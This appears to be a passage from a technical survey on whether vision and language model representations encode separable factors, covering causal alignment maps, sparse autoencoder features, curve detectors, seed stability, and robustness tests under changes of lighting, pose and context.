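Most studies allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, and under fairly weak conditions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can calculate the algorithm's variables by itself. Another is that, for every possible answer, some activations make the network give that answer. The map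 can then choose activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires.

Tests on language models with random weights confirmed this. Flexible maps scored 100 percent on the task with two names, although these models could not do the task at all. Probes raise the same doubt, but it is more serious here because a causal test was supposed to settle it.

Linear maps avoid the problem but can miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, though one of their results suggests a partial answer. The map needed for a perfect score became simpler as a model trained, so its simplicity is some evidence about the network. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights would be a sensible minimum check, as it is for probes.

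### Steering one concept without moving the others

In steering, a researcher sets a code to a chosen value, often a high one, and checks whether the output changes as expected. A good result needs the intended change and no others, but most studies measure only one concept at a time.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They passed these sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. To obtain codes that might each stand for one concept, they trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

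The features scored well on the usual measures. Most were informative about only one concept, and simple probes could recover every concept from them, although each concept was usually spread over about ten features.

The researchers then took the feature most strongly correlated with each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", and set it to five times its highest normal activation. A probe on the model's final layer measured how the evidence for every concept changed. Their selectivity score is the change for the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes for all unrelated concepts.

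| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.37 |

These are averages for training data in which two concept values had a correlation of only 0.1. In every case, the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. The sum covers several concepts, so a score below 1 does not mean any single side effect was larger than the main effect. Some features did much better than average, with selectivity of up to 1.01 in these six cases.

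When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so interference between features was not the cause. Each feature acted independently but affected several concepts.

Changing a feature can have side effects even if the feature responds to only one thing. Suppose a code in a vision model is active only when a hull is in view, and later layers treat a hull as evidence of water. The code is perfectly disentangled as a detector, but raising it also makes the model more likely to report water. Although that inference may be reasonable, it means an engineer can't use the code to change one variable and leave the rest alone.

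The problem may be smaller than the experiment suggests. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum pushes the model far outside its usual range. The feature that best detects a concept may also be the wrong one to steer. Mueller and colleagues cite work in which the features that detect a concept hardly overlapped with those that control it in the output. A probe measured the effects, so some of the changes may never have reached the model's output. Even so, the result is a clear reason not to assume that a high disentanglement score means concepts can be controlled separately.

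Similar trouble appears in vision, as the earlier example of editing the viewing-direction plane in PixArt-α showed.

### How far a causal result reaches

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many claims about the insides of language models go beyond their evidence, and that this is why the findings often fail to generalise. They sort claims into three levels, which apply equally well to the tile classifier.

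A probe that reads the lamp's brightness from a layer supports the claim that the layer's codes and the lamp vary together on these images. The codes and the network's decisions might still both depend on something else in an earlier layer. If swapping or erasing the code changes the decisions, this supports a claim about the intervention's average effect on the images tested, though the lamp may also affect decisions by other routes. A third kind of claim concerns a single case, such as whether the network would have accepted a particular rejected tile if its lamp code had been lower. A researcher can test this by rerunning the network on that image with the edit. Predicting the result of an untried edit requires a model of how the network's variables depend on each other.

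Whether an experiment can separate the effects of two variables also depends on how those variables changed. If the lamp and the tile's colour always change together in the image pairs, no analysis of those pairs can show which one caused an effect. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and differ noticeably only when a magnet is brought near.

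Some researchers judge a method by whether it improves a measurable result, even if nobody understands why. That may be enough for a machine that always works under the same lighting. *Position* argues that success on a test set does not show when the method will stop working. It cites a case in which removing a set of components suppressed a behaviour on the test inputs, but the same components were an unreliable guide once the inputs changed.

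## Do single neurons or sparse features stand for single factors?

If each unit in a network responded to a single factor, an engineer could read the factor straight from the unit, without a probe. The best-known units that seem to work this way are the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an early convolutional image classifier. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined how these units respond to curves of different orientations and radii. They report that each unit prefers curves of one orientation and responds less the further a curve turns from it. Ten such units in one layer cover all orientations. The units fire at only about 10 percent of positions in an image, and the curve's brightness, texture and colour do not affect them. The researchers call this account slightly simplified.

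Nobody trained these units to detect curves. InceptionV1's training rewarded only correct labels for whole images.

Drawn curves test orientation well because a researcher can rotate one without changing anything else. If the response peaks at one angle, the unit is sensitive to orientation, but it might also respond to things that appear only in photographs. A unit that ignores brightness can also still be affected by lighting. For example, a lamp can cast a shadow with a curved edge on a flat wall, and a detector that works as described should respond to that edge.

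Some units also respond to more than one orientation. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) notes that certain families of curve-detecting units repeat their response every 180 degrees instead of every 360. Such a unit responds equally to the top and bottom of a wheel, so its output can't be used to tell them apart.

### An image made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation is another way to find out what a unit detects. Starting from noise, a program repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the unit's response, and a person then looks at the result. The image for a curve detector should ideally show curves.

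The method finds only the unit's peak. If a unit responds almost as strongly to fur as to curves, the image will still show a curve. The image that produces the peak may also be unlike any photograph. Suppose a unit's response is c + q, where c measures curvature and varies between 0 and 1 in photographs, while q is 0 in every photograph but reaches 10 for one artificial pattern. The visualisation will show the artificial pattern, even though curvature fully explains the unit's responses to photographs. The dormant direction in the previous section could mislead researchers in a similar way.

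*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes feature visualisation as an aid to intuition that produces synthetic images. It can suggest what a unit detects, but testing the suggestion requires real photographs or controlled drawings.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Many units respond to several unrelated things, possibly because superposition packs extra features into a layer. A sparse autoencoder tries to find those features without labels. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the standard form. For an activation vector x from the network under study, it computes

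z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z usually has many more entries than x, and each entry is the strength of one feature. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from them. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features, with λ setting the balance. The directions usually have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

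The penalty also removes weak features. If a feature alone accounts for an activation of strength s, the loss is lowest when its code is s − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a code of 0.9, and one of strength 0.05 gets a code of 0. Top-k autoencoders avoid the penalty by keeping the k largest strengths for each input and setting the rest to zero.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the network's early layers. Some of its features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between those the known detectors prefer. The network therefore held information about more curves than examining its individual units had shown.

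### Merged, split and overlapping features

Sparse features do not always stand for single factors. Suppose a hull adds (1, 0) to a layer's activations and water adds (0, 1), so a boat on water gives (1, 1). Separate features for hulls and water reconstruct this with strengths of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A single diagonal feature of the same length needs a strength of only about 1.41. If an autoencoder's loss penalizes total strength and it has room for another feature, it can therefore lower its loss by adding one for boats on water, even if it already has separate features for hulls and water.

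The loss splits a continuous factor across several features. Suppose a layer encodes a curve's orientation as a point on a circle of radius 1. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so each feature can represent only points on its own side of the circle, and covering the whole circle takes at least three features. Adding more features lowers the penalty, because points between two neighbouring features then need less total strength. With n evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between two neighbours needs a total strength of 1/cos(180°/n), which is 1.41 for four features, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen.

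*Structuring Sparsity* reports this kind of splitting in InceptionV1, where the network's units and the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders each cover only part of the circle of orientations. The paper instead groups codes into blocks and penalises the number of active blocks, so several codes in a block can be active together without adding to the penalty. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation and represented the whole circle. On this account, a single curve detector captures only part of the orientation factor, and the group as a whole represents it.

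*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes another known failure, feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature that seems to detect boats might not activate for sailing boats because another feature detects those, and an engineer who checked it only on motorboats would not notice.

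Features with similar directions cause a different problem. Suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first is present, with strength 1. An encoder that compares the activation with each direction gets 1 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second, so it reports both. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that recovery in a single pass is guaranteed only when the directions overlap little. Their alternative finds the best-matching direction, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. In the example, it finds the first feature and stops because nothing remains. On handwritten digits, this method gave better reconstructions than four common single-pass designs for a given number of active features. It learned both whole-digit shapes and pen strokes. The main experiments did not compare the features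 with known factors, so they give weaker evidence about recovery than about reconstruction.

### When labels are enough

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training a classifier should produce codes for single factors. They assume that the image determines all the factors v, and that the probability of each class y is proportional to exp(w_y · v), where w_y is a list of weights. The labels depend on q independent combinations of the factors, and q may be smaller than the number of factors. For example, if the factors are reflectance, light and camera height, and the labels depend only on camera height and the sum of reflectance and light, then q is 2.

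Let the encoder have M codes. If M is at least q, every encoder with the lowest possible loss has the form

codes = Av + (a remainder that the classifier ignores),

where A is a fixed matrix. The proof compares the logarithms of class probabilities, as Roeder and colleagues and Reizinger and colleagues did. The remainder can be anything, including an extra code for lighting of the kind that Sevetlidis constructed.

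If M is less than q, the best encoder is generically nonlinear. "Generically" excludes special cases such as classes with identical weights. The proof starts by supposing that a linear encoder is best, and derives a contradiction:

1. A linear encoder with too few codes gives all zeros along a whole line of factor values. On that line the network assigns every class the same probability, although the true probabilities change.
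2. If the encoder is optimal, no small change to the codes can improve the predictions at any point on the line. The true probabilities are proportional to exponentials that grow at different rates, so this is possible only if the classifier's final weights are the same for every class.
3. With identical weights, the classifier ignores the codes entirely and guesses evenly for every image. Even a slightly informative linear encoder does better, so the original one was not the best.

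Zhou and Klindt tested this on simulated data with q = 8. A nonlinear encoder reached a lower loss than a linear one with two, four or six codes, for all three distributions of factors. With eight or ten codes, both reached almost the lowest possible loss.

Real classifiers often have enough codes by this standard. With 1,000 classes, q is at most 999, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 codes before its final layer. The assumptions that are harder to satisfy are that the image determines every factor, that class probabilities follow the formula, and that training finds the best solution.

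### Why an energy cost can separate the factors

The matrix A may still mix all the factors. Zhou and Klindt prove that two further conditions remove this mixing. The codes must not be negative, and training must favor codes with low energy, meaning a small average squared value.

Take two independent factors, each with an exponential distribution of mean 1 and variance 1. (An exponential distribution has its peak at zero and a long tail of larger values.) If each code equals one factor, the average energy is 2 per code, or 4 in total. Compare this with the mixed codes

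0.8v₁ + 0.6v₂ and 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂.

Each still has a variance of 1 but now has a mean of 1.4, so the total energy is 2 × (1 + 1.96) = 5.92, which is more than the separate codes use. If negative codes were possible, 0.8v₁ − 0.6v₂ and 0.8v₂ − 0.6v₁ would use only 2.08, so both conditions are necessary.

The theorem assumes that the variance of the codes within classes is fixed, because an encoder could otherwise save energy by shrinking all its codes. It also requires exactly as many codes as factors, equally common classes, and factors that are independent and exponentially distributed within every class. An exponential distribution peaks at zero, which may suit the amount of snow in a photograph but is a poor fit for illumination, which is almost never zero in a usable picture.

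In simulations that met the conditions, the codes slowly came to match single factors. They stayed mixed when the last layer could produce negative values or when the factors lay on a sphere, as in Reizinger and colleagues' theory. Moderate departures from most of the assumptions had little effect on the match, but allowing the factors themselves to be negative substantially reduced it.

### Sparse factors and the spark condition

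Sometimes there are more factors than codes, and the factors are still recoverable because few are present at once. This depends on the spark of the matrix that compresses the factors, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. (Each column gives one factor's effect on the compressed values.) If at most k factors are non-zero in any image, the condition is

spark > 2k.

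If two different sets of k factors produced the same values, subtracting one description from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k columns equal to zero. This is impossible when the spark is above 2k.

Suppose three factors affect two codes through the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Any two columns are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. If only one factor is ever present, the spark is more than twice the number of factors present, so the factor can be recovered. For example, the codes (2, 0) can only come from the first factor at strength 2. If two factors can be present, the spark would have to be more than 4, and recovery can fail. The codes (1, 1) could then come from the first two factors together or from the third alone.

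For labels that depend on q combinations of a larger number of factors, the spark can be at most q + 1, so the condition requires k, the number of factors present at once, to be at most q/2. The brightness and direction of the light, the height of the camera and the exposure have some value in every photograph. Each counts towards k unless its usual value happens to be zero, which leaves room for fewer other factors.

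Zhou and Klindt prove that, under this condition and with M at least q, a classifier's codes preserve enough information to determine every factor. Recovering the factors requires a sparse method. In their simulations, a sparse decoder fitted with the true factor values recovered the factors almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear decoder reached an R² of only about q divided by the number of factors.

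A sparse autoencoder is not given factor values and must learn both the directions and the strengths. In the simulations, a comparable unsupervised method reached an MCC of about 0.86 when only one factor was present at a time, and clearly less when more were present. The theorem guarantees that a unique sparse solution exists once the matrix is known, but not that training will find the matrix.

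### Vision models and monkey cortex

The true factors of photographs are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If two systems both recover single factors, a unit that clearly detects one thing should have a counterpart in the other. They scored each unit's interpretability automatically and compared that score with the unit's highest correlation with any unit in the other system.

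The relation was positive for all 12 comparisons among four vision models (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers). This is consistent with the theory but could have another explanation. The models learned from photographs of similar things, so a unit that responds to something distinctive in one network may have a close match in another, even if neither network has recovered the factors in general.

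The brain data came from 110 neurons in one macaque and 58 in another, recorded in the inferior temporal cortex while the animals viewed 3,200 images. The correlations between interpretability and best match were 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.31) in the two directions. Neither was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the results are too weak to support the theory.

### Training again with another random seed

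If features belonged to the network, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer should find the same ones. This agreement between runs is called statistical identifiability. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested it on two pretrained vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five autoencoders in each of three set-ups.

Li first paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, so that the directions in each pair agreed as closely as possible overall. But features with the same direction can still be active on different parts of an image. The main test therefore removed a feature's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the encoder, and recorded the change δ in the output. It then did the same with the feature's partner to get δ′, and calculated

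error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖².

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A partner whose removal has the same effect at half the size just passes.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per autoencoder | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Features active on an image patch, on average | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with closely matching weights | 20% | 52% | 79% |
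| Pairs that pass the removal test | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Features that pass in all four other runs | 8% | 33% | 58% |

Almost no pairs passed when Li replaced the second autoencoder with one whose directions stayed random or one trained on noise, so the matches are real. Even in the best case, about two-fifths of the sampled features had no match in at least one run. An engineer who removed a "glare" feature and then retrained the autoencoder might find no equivalent feature in the new one.

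Splitting explains little of the disagreement. Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features, and the share that passed rose by less than three percentage points. The autoencoders learned from only 4,000 images, so more data might improve the agreement. In an earlier trial at layer 11 of DINOv2, 41 percent of pairs passed when the autoencoders had 6,144 features, compared with 70 percent when they had 3,072.

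Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They prove that if activations are sparse combinations of fixed features, larger autoencoders with suitably chosen sparsity recover more of those features, starting with the most common. In tests on text embeddings, about 70 percent of the features from autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in autoencoders of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. These tests compared autoencoder sizes on text, whereas Li compared seeds in vision models, so both findings can be right.

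### Attempts to make features stable

Fel and colleagues introduced the archetypal sparse autoencoder in 2025 to learn a more stable set of features from large vision models. According to Li, later work by Brzozowski and Chung traced its stability to how training starts and to the metric used to measure it. If training runs produce similar features because they start from similar directions, their agreement is weaker evidence that the network contains those features. Li also cites a method by Choi and colleagues that makes concepts more consistent by optimising the codes for each input separately and constraining the training.

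Treating groups of features as the basic unit may be more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Li also describes, found that subspaces reproduce across seeds where single features do not. This fits the curve results well. Two runs could divide the same circle of orientations at different angles, so no feature in one would exactly match a feature in the other.

Li's test can at least identify the features that do reproduce. A version that needs less computation compares what two features add to the layer, without running the rest of the encoder. Its results differed from the full test's on at most 1.3 percent of pairs in the first set of test images, but it can't completely replace the full test. One pair looked alike at the layer, with an error of 0.18, but had an error of 0.45 at the output, and this difference persisted on new images.

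### Comparing features with human labels

A feature can recur across runs without matching the concept a person assigns to it. Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on ImageNet activations from DINOv3, a large vision model. They then compared the features with labelled regions in ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, using the labels to find the single feature that best predicted each class, such as person or toilet.

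They scored these features by average precision. This score is 1 if every image patch in the class gets a higher feature value than every patch outside it, and it falls as patches outside the class rank above patches in it.

| Method | Vision model | Mean average precision | Classes with a score of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | DINOv3 | 0.031 | 3% |
| Principal components | DINOv3 | 0.093 | 8% |
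| Plain sparse autoencoder | DINOv3 | 0.224 | 26% |
| Nested top-k autoencoder | DINOv3 | 0.389 | 58% |
| Nested top-k autoencoder | Perception Encoder | 0.110 | 9% |

The nested design, also called a Matryoshka autoencoder, trains its first features to rebuild the activations both on their own and together with the rest. This encourages the first features to be general. The nested design did much better than older methods, but 42 percent of the classes still had no feature that reached even a modest score of 0.3. The choice of vision model mattered at least as much as the choice of autoencoder.

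Autoencoders trained and tested on fish photographs reached a mean average precision of 0.543 for ten body parts. Parts that covered more patches had better features, and rare parts were substantially harder to capture, as Peng and colleagues' theory would predict. In safety uses, the important factor may be an unusual obstacle, which autoencoders could also capture poorly.

Olson and colleagues counted features that respond to nearly all ImageNet classes under one broader concept, such as whales. Across all layers of DINOv2, they found 479 such features among 491,520, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none among the network's 61,440 original units. The autoencoders found groupings that single units do not represent. But the 479 are only about one feature in a thousand, and a feature that responds to just one class automatically gets a perfect score.

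### Features that should change when the picture changes

A feature can match a label by responding to something that usually accompanies it. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one labelled property. In one set, an image editor changed a property of a bird, for example by turning a plain breast into a spotted one. In the other, it removed an object such as a car or an umbrella from a busy scene.

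They first matched each property to as many as three features, since one property may be spread over several. They then measured how often the matched features switched on or off as they should:

score = (average change for the added property) − (average change for the removed property).

If the "spotted" features switch on in 60 percent of the pairs, the "plain" features switch off in 50 percent, and nothing changes the wrong way, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. A perfect score is 2, and features that don't respond to the edits score 0.

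On the original bird photographs, every kind of autoencoder matched the labels much worse than linear probes trained on the same embeddings. So the embeddings contain information about the birds that no small set of features isolates. Larger autoencoders often matched the labels better, but some responded less reliably to the edits. For top-k autoencoders trained on birds, the editing score peaked at a small size and then dropped sharply, even as the match with the labels kept improving. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes for this reason.

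They also scored an untrained autoencoder as a control. It scored clearly lower than the trained ones on their own two measures, but almost the same on a common measure of whether a feature responds to similar images. On another common measure, which checks whether similar images stay close together, it scored higher than the trained ones. Good scores on these common measures are therefore weak evidence that features are meaningful.

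Human labels are limited too. Li wanted to know whether features that reproduce across seeds also keep the same name, but the object labels covered too few features for Li to find out.

### No clear case for lighting or pose

None of these evaluations shows that a sparse autoencoder recovers lighting or camera pose as a separate feature. The labels cover objects, body parts, colours, shapes and patterns. The edited bird pictures keep the bird's pose and the background fixed by design, so they cannot test for lighting or camera pose. The closest example is curve orientation, which was spread over several units and features.

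Viewing direction would probably split in the same way. In *Beyond the Training Cameras* it occupied a plane, and a single non-negative feature can represent only one direction in a plane. A block of two codes could in principle cover the whole plane, as one block did for curves, but the published curve result does not show that this works for cameras or lamps.

The brightness of the light is also hard to capture in a single sparse feature. An autoencoder can store the average brightness in its offset b_dec, but its strengths cannot be negative, so it needs one feature for scenes brighter than average and another for darker ones. At least one of them would be active in almost every image, which the sparsity penalty discourages. To measure the light, an engineer would have to find the relevant features and use images with known lighting to learn how to combine them, which amounts to training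 a probe.

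## Do the variables keep their meaning when the conditions change?

Suppose an engineer uses images of pale and dark tiles under lamps of 50 and 100 units to fit a probe that reads a tile's reflectance from a network's codes. The codes keep their meaning if the same probe still gives the right reflectance after something else in the scene changes.

A change in conditions can introduce an unseen value or an unseen combination of familiar values. A lamp set to 200 units gives an unseen value. If the engineer's images showed dark tiles only under the bright lamp, a dark tile under the dim lamp is an unseen combination. A network can handle one kind of change and fail on the other. The robot-arm encoder described earlier failed on an unseen value when the test images were darker than those in training. For models trained on billions of web images, nobody can list what the training data contained,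 so researchers usually test conditions that are rare rather than strictly new.

### Changing one condition at a time

Two ordinary photographs of mugs differ in the mug, the lighting, the camera and the table, so if a model gets one wrong, it is unclear which difference caused the error. A renderer can change only the lighting.

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built 3DB, a system for such tests, and tried it on a ResNet-18 with 69.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet. When they rendered 16 objects in 20 surroundings, the network's average accuracy in the "gray pier" scene was a fifth of that in the "factory yard". Covering objects with animal skins, such as zebra or crocodile, cut accuracy by 90 to 95 percent on images the network had previously classified correctly.

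The network recognised a coffee mug best against skies, fields and mountains, where mugs are rare, and worst indoors. This complicates the usual account that networks use backgrounds as shortcuts. Surroundings with more edges caused more errors, so clutter seems to have mattered more than whether a mug belonged there. When the researchers swapped the liquid in the mug among water, milk and coffee, the predicted label stayed the same from only 20.7 percent of viewpoints.

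Conditions can also interact. The network usually recognised an orange at double size, but it failed to do so in one sunlit mountain scene. A test that varies size against a single background would not reveal this interaction.

Failures on rendered images could be artefacts of the renderer. To check, Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt some scenes in a real room, choosing five where the network had succeeded and five where it had failed for each object. The network's result on the photograph matched its result on the rendering 85 percent of the time. Agreement was lower for metal objects, whose reflections are hard to render.

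The other approach is to plan the photographs. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects at home and gave them random instructions for the object's rotation, its background and the camera's viewpoint. They collected 50,000 test images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared classes, leading networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

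Part of that drop occurred because ObjectNet photographs often show several objects, and a network may name the wrong one. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, gave the networks only the part of each photograph inside a box drawn around the target. This recovered about 10 to 15 points of the reported loss. In his own runs, accuracy on bananas rose from 27 to 70 percent. A large gap remained, so the unusual poses and viewpoints probably did matter, but the original figure overstates their effect.

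ObjectNet also varies its three conditions together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) therefore return to rendering in *MAPS*. Their collection has 2,618 objects in 560 ImageNet classes, and users can set nine scene properties independently: four for the camera, three for the light and two for the background colour. They first searched for settings under which at least one standard network recognised each object, so that later failures could not come from a bad 3D model. They then tested 20 networks and used regression to estimate how strongly each property affected recognition. Camera distance and elevation were the main sources of failure in all 20, including the most accurate.

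Such rankings depend on how far the researcher moves each control. A distant object covers few pixels, and no encoder can recover details that the image does not contain. All 20 networks learned from ImageNet alone, so the results may not apply to models with much larger training sets.

### Where the gap stands now

Much of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet has closed. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares five image encoders that classify pictures without training on the test's classes. They score 80 to 84 percent on ImageNet and 73 to 82 percent on ObjectNet, with a difference of 1.6 to 7.4 points for each encoder. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. *Perception Encoder* (2025) notes that the usual ObjectNet test leaves out many of the classes, which biases the result. Web-scale training data also probably include many more unusual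 angles and backgrounds than ImageNet does, so the improvement may come from having seen such conditions rather than from codes that are independent of them.

Tests that isolate one condition give more mixed results. Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *AppCon-Bench*, rendered objects in 135 materials, ten shapes and six lightings. They showed people and 12 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, a reference object and asked them to choose the candidate made of the same material. Either the lighting or the shape differed between the reference and the candidates, but never both. A harder task also showed extra objects as context. The table compares people with the best model, Qwen3.8-27B.

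| Task | What changed | Guessing | Humans | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two candidates | lighting | 50% | 77% | 80% |
| two candidates | shape | 50% | 83% | 74% |
| three candidates, with context | lighting | 33% | 62% | 63% |
| three candidates, with context | shape | 33% | 65% | 56% |

The model did about as well as people when the lighting changed, but clearly worse when the shape changed. People also made many mistakes, so matching them doesn't mean the model recognizes materials reliably. The study covered only open-weight models, and an older one, LLaVA-1.6, did no better than chance.

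Rotation is harder still, at least when the question is about the rotation itself. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open models were right 84 percent of the time about whether an object had turned, but only 37 percent of the time about whether it had turned by more or less than 90 degrees. On the second question, guessing would score 33 percent, and people scored 93 percent. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) showed models pairs of letters and asked whether rotating one would give the other. GPT-5.2 recognised only 53 percent of the true rotations of printed letters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79 percent. Newer models have since replaced both. The models did well on photographs and much worse on sketches, which suggests that they recognise the object and use that to guess the answer.

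A model that cannot measure an object's rotation may still recognise the object. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models the same objects upright and rotated, without any background, and offered two names for each. People chose correctly for 98.9 percent of the rotated objects. The best of five pure vision networks scored 70.1 percent, although all five were nearly perfect on upright objects. Most vision-language models also did much worse on the rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent. The researchers had chosen about half of the rotated views because those views fooled another network, so the overall scores exaggerate the networks' weakness. On the other half, the best pure vision network still scored only 82 percent.

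The order of difficulty is the same for robots. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), moving the camera or changing the robot's starting position did the most harm to the performance of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. New lighting or backgrounds did less. Models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist were less affected.

Lighting is not always the easier condition, though. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) examines how CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, score the match between a rendered scene and its description. Moving the camera from overhead to eye level shifted the scores of CLIP-type models by 21 to 39 percent and those of BLIP-2 by 168 percent, but lighting was also among the largest influences, ahead of background. The lighting varied by about 5.25 photographic stops, a 38-fold range of brightness. A person would also see less at the extremes, so not all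 of the shift from lighting is an error.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar company

Tests of unusual surroundings need a measure of what is usual. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, use normalised pointwise mutual information. If p(i) is the share of images that contain object i, and p(i, j) the share that contain both i and j, then

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)).

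Suppose boats appear in 10 percent of images and birds in 10 percent. If 4 percent of images contain both, the NPMI is 0.43, so they are typical companions. If only 0.1 percent contain both, the NPMI is −0.33. It would be 0 if boats and birds appeared independently of each other.

Gairola and colleagues used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, to compare images of an object among other objects that typically appear with it to images of the same kind of object among atypical ones. All five families of current models they tested did worse when the surrounding objects were atypical, by 5.4 points for the least affected model and 11.0 for the most affected. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not close, and more training data did not narrow it.

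Photographs of objects with odd companions may also be harder for other reasons, such as the objects being smaller. To control for this, the researchers generated 5,523 scenes with planned layouts, some of which combine objects that never appear together in COCO's training images, such as a toaster and a giraffe. They also pasted unlikely companions into the training images of some models, which reduced the gap by up to 23 points on the generated scenes but by at most 1.6 points on photographs.

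Consistency alone is a poor measure of success in these tests. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one model scored 100 percent for robustness to changes of orientation but named only 1.8 percent of the objects correctly.

### Why sums and right angles help with new combinations

No training set can contain every object in every pose under every light. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what an encoder's representations must look like for a simple classifier trained on some of these combinations to work on all of them.

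Suppose a tile is pale or dark, and the lamp over it is bright or dim. Two encoders each produce a pair of codes, which is the sum of a part for the tile and a part for the lamp. In both, the tile's part is (1, 0) for pale and (−1, 0) for dark. In the first encoder, the lamp's part is (0, 1) for bright and (0, −1) for dim, at right angles to the tile's. In the second, it is (0.8, 0.6) for bright and (−0.8, −0.6) for dim.

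| Tile and lamp | Codes, right angle | Codes, slanted |
|---|---|---|
| pale, bright | (1, 1) | (1.8, 0.6) |
| pale, dim | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.6) |
| dark, bright | (−1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| dark, dim | (−1, −1) | (−1.8, −0.6) |

Suppose the training images include every combination except a pale tile under a dim lamp. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss tends towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. If the directions are at right angles, the boundary between pale and dark falls where the first code is 0. The missing tile's first code is 1, so the classifier correctly labels it pale. If the directions are slanted, the boundary falls where the first code is 0.8. The missing tile's first code is then 0.2, so the classifier wrongly labels it dark because the lamp is dim. A different boundary would separate all four combinations, but training on the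 other three doesn't favour it.

The theorem in the paper covers k factors with two values each and a linear classifier for each factor. It makes three demands:

- **Divisibility.** The classifiers can give every combination of answers somewhere in the space of codes.
- **Transferability.** Classifiers fitted on any permitted training set are right on all combinations.
- **Stability.** Classifiers fitted on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

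The permitted sets can be all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Alternatively, they can be all sets that consist of one starting combination and k others, each of which changes one factor. For ten factors, that means 513 of the 1,024 combinations in the first case and only 11 in the second. Uselis and colleagues prove that under either rule the codes must have the form

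z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k,

where each part depends on one factor, and the change in one part is at right angles to the change in every other. The converse also holds: codes with this form meet all three demands.

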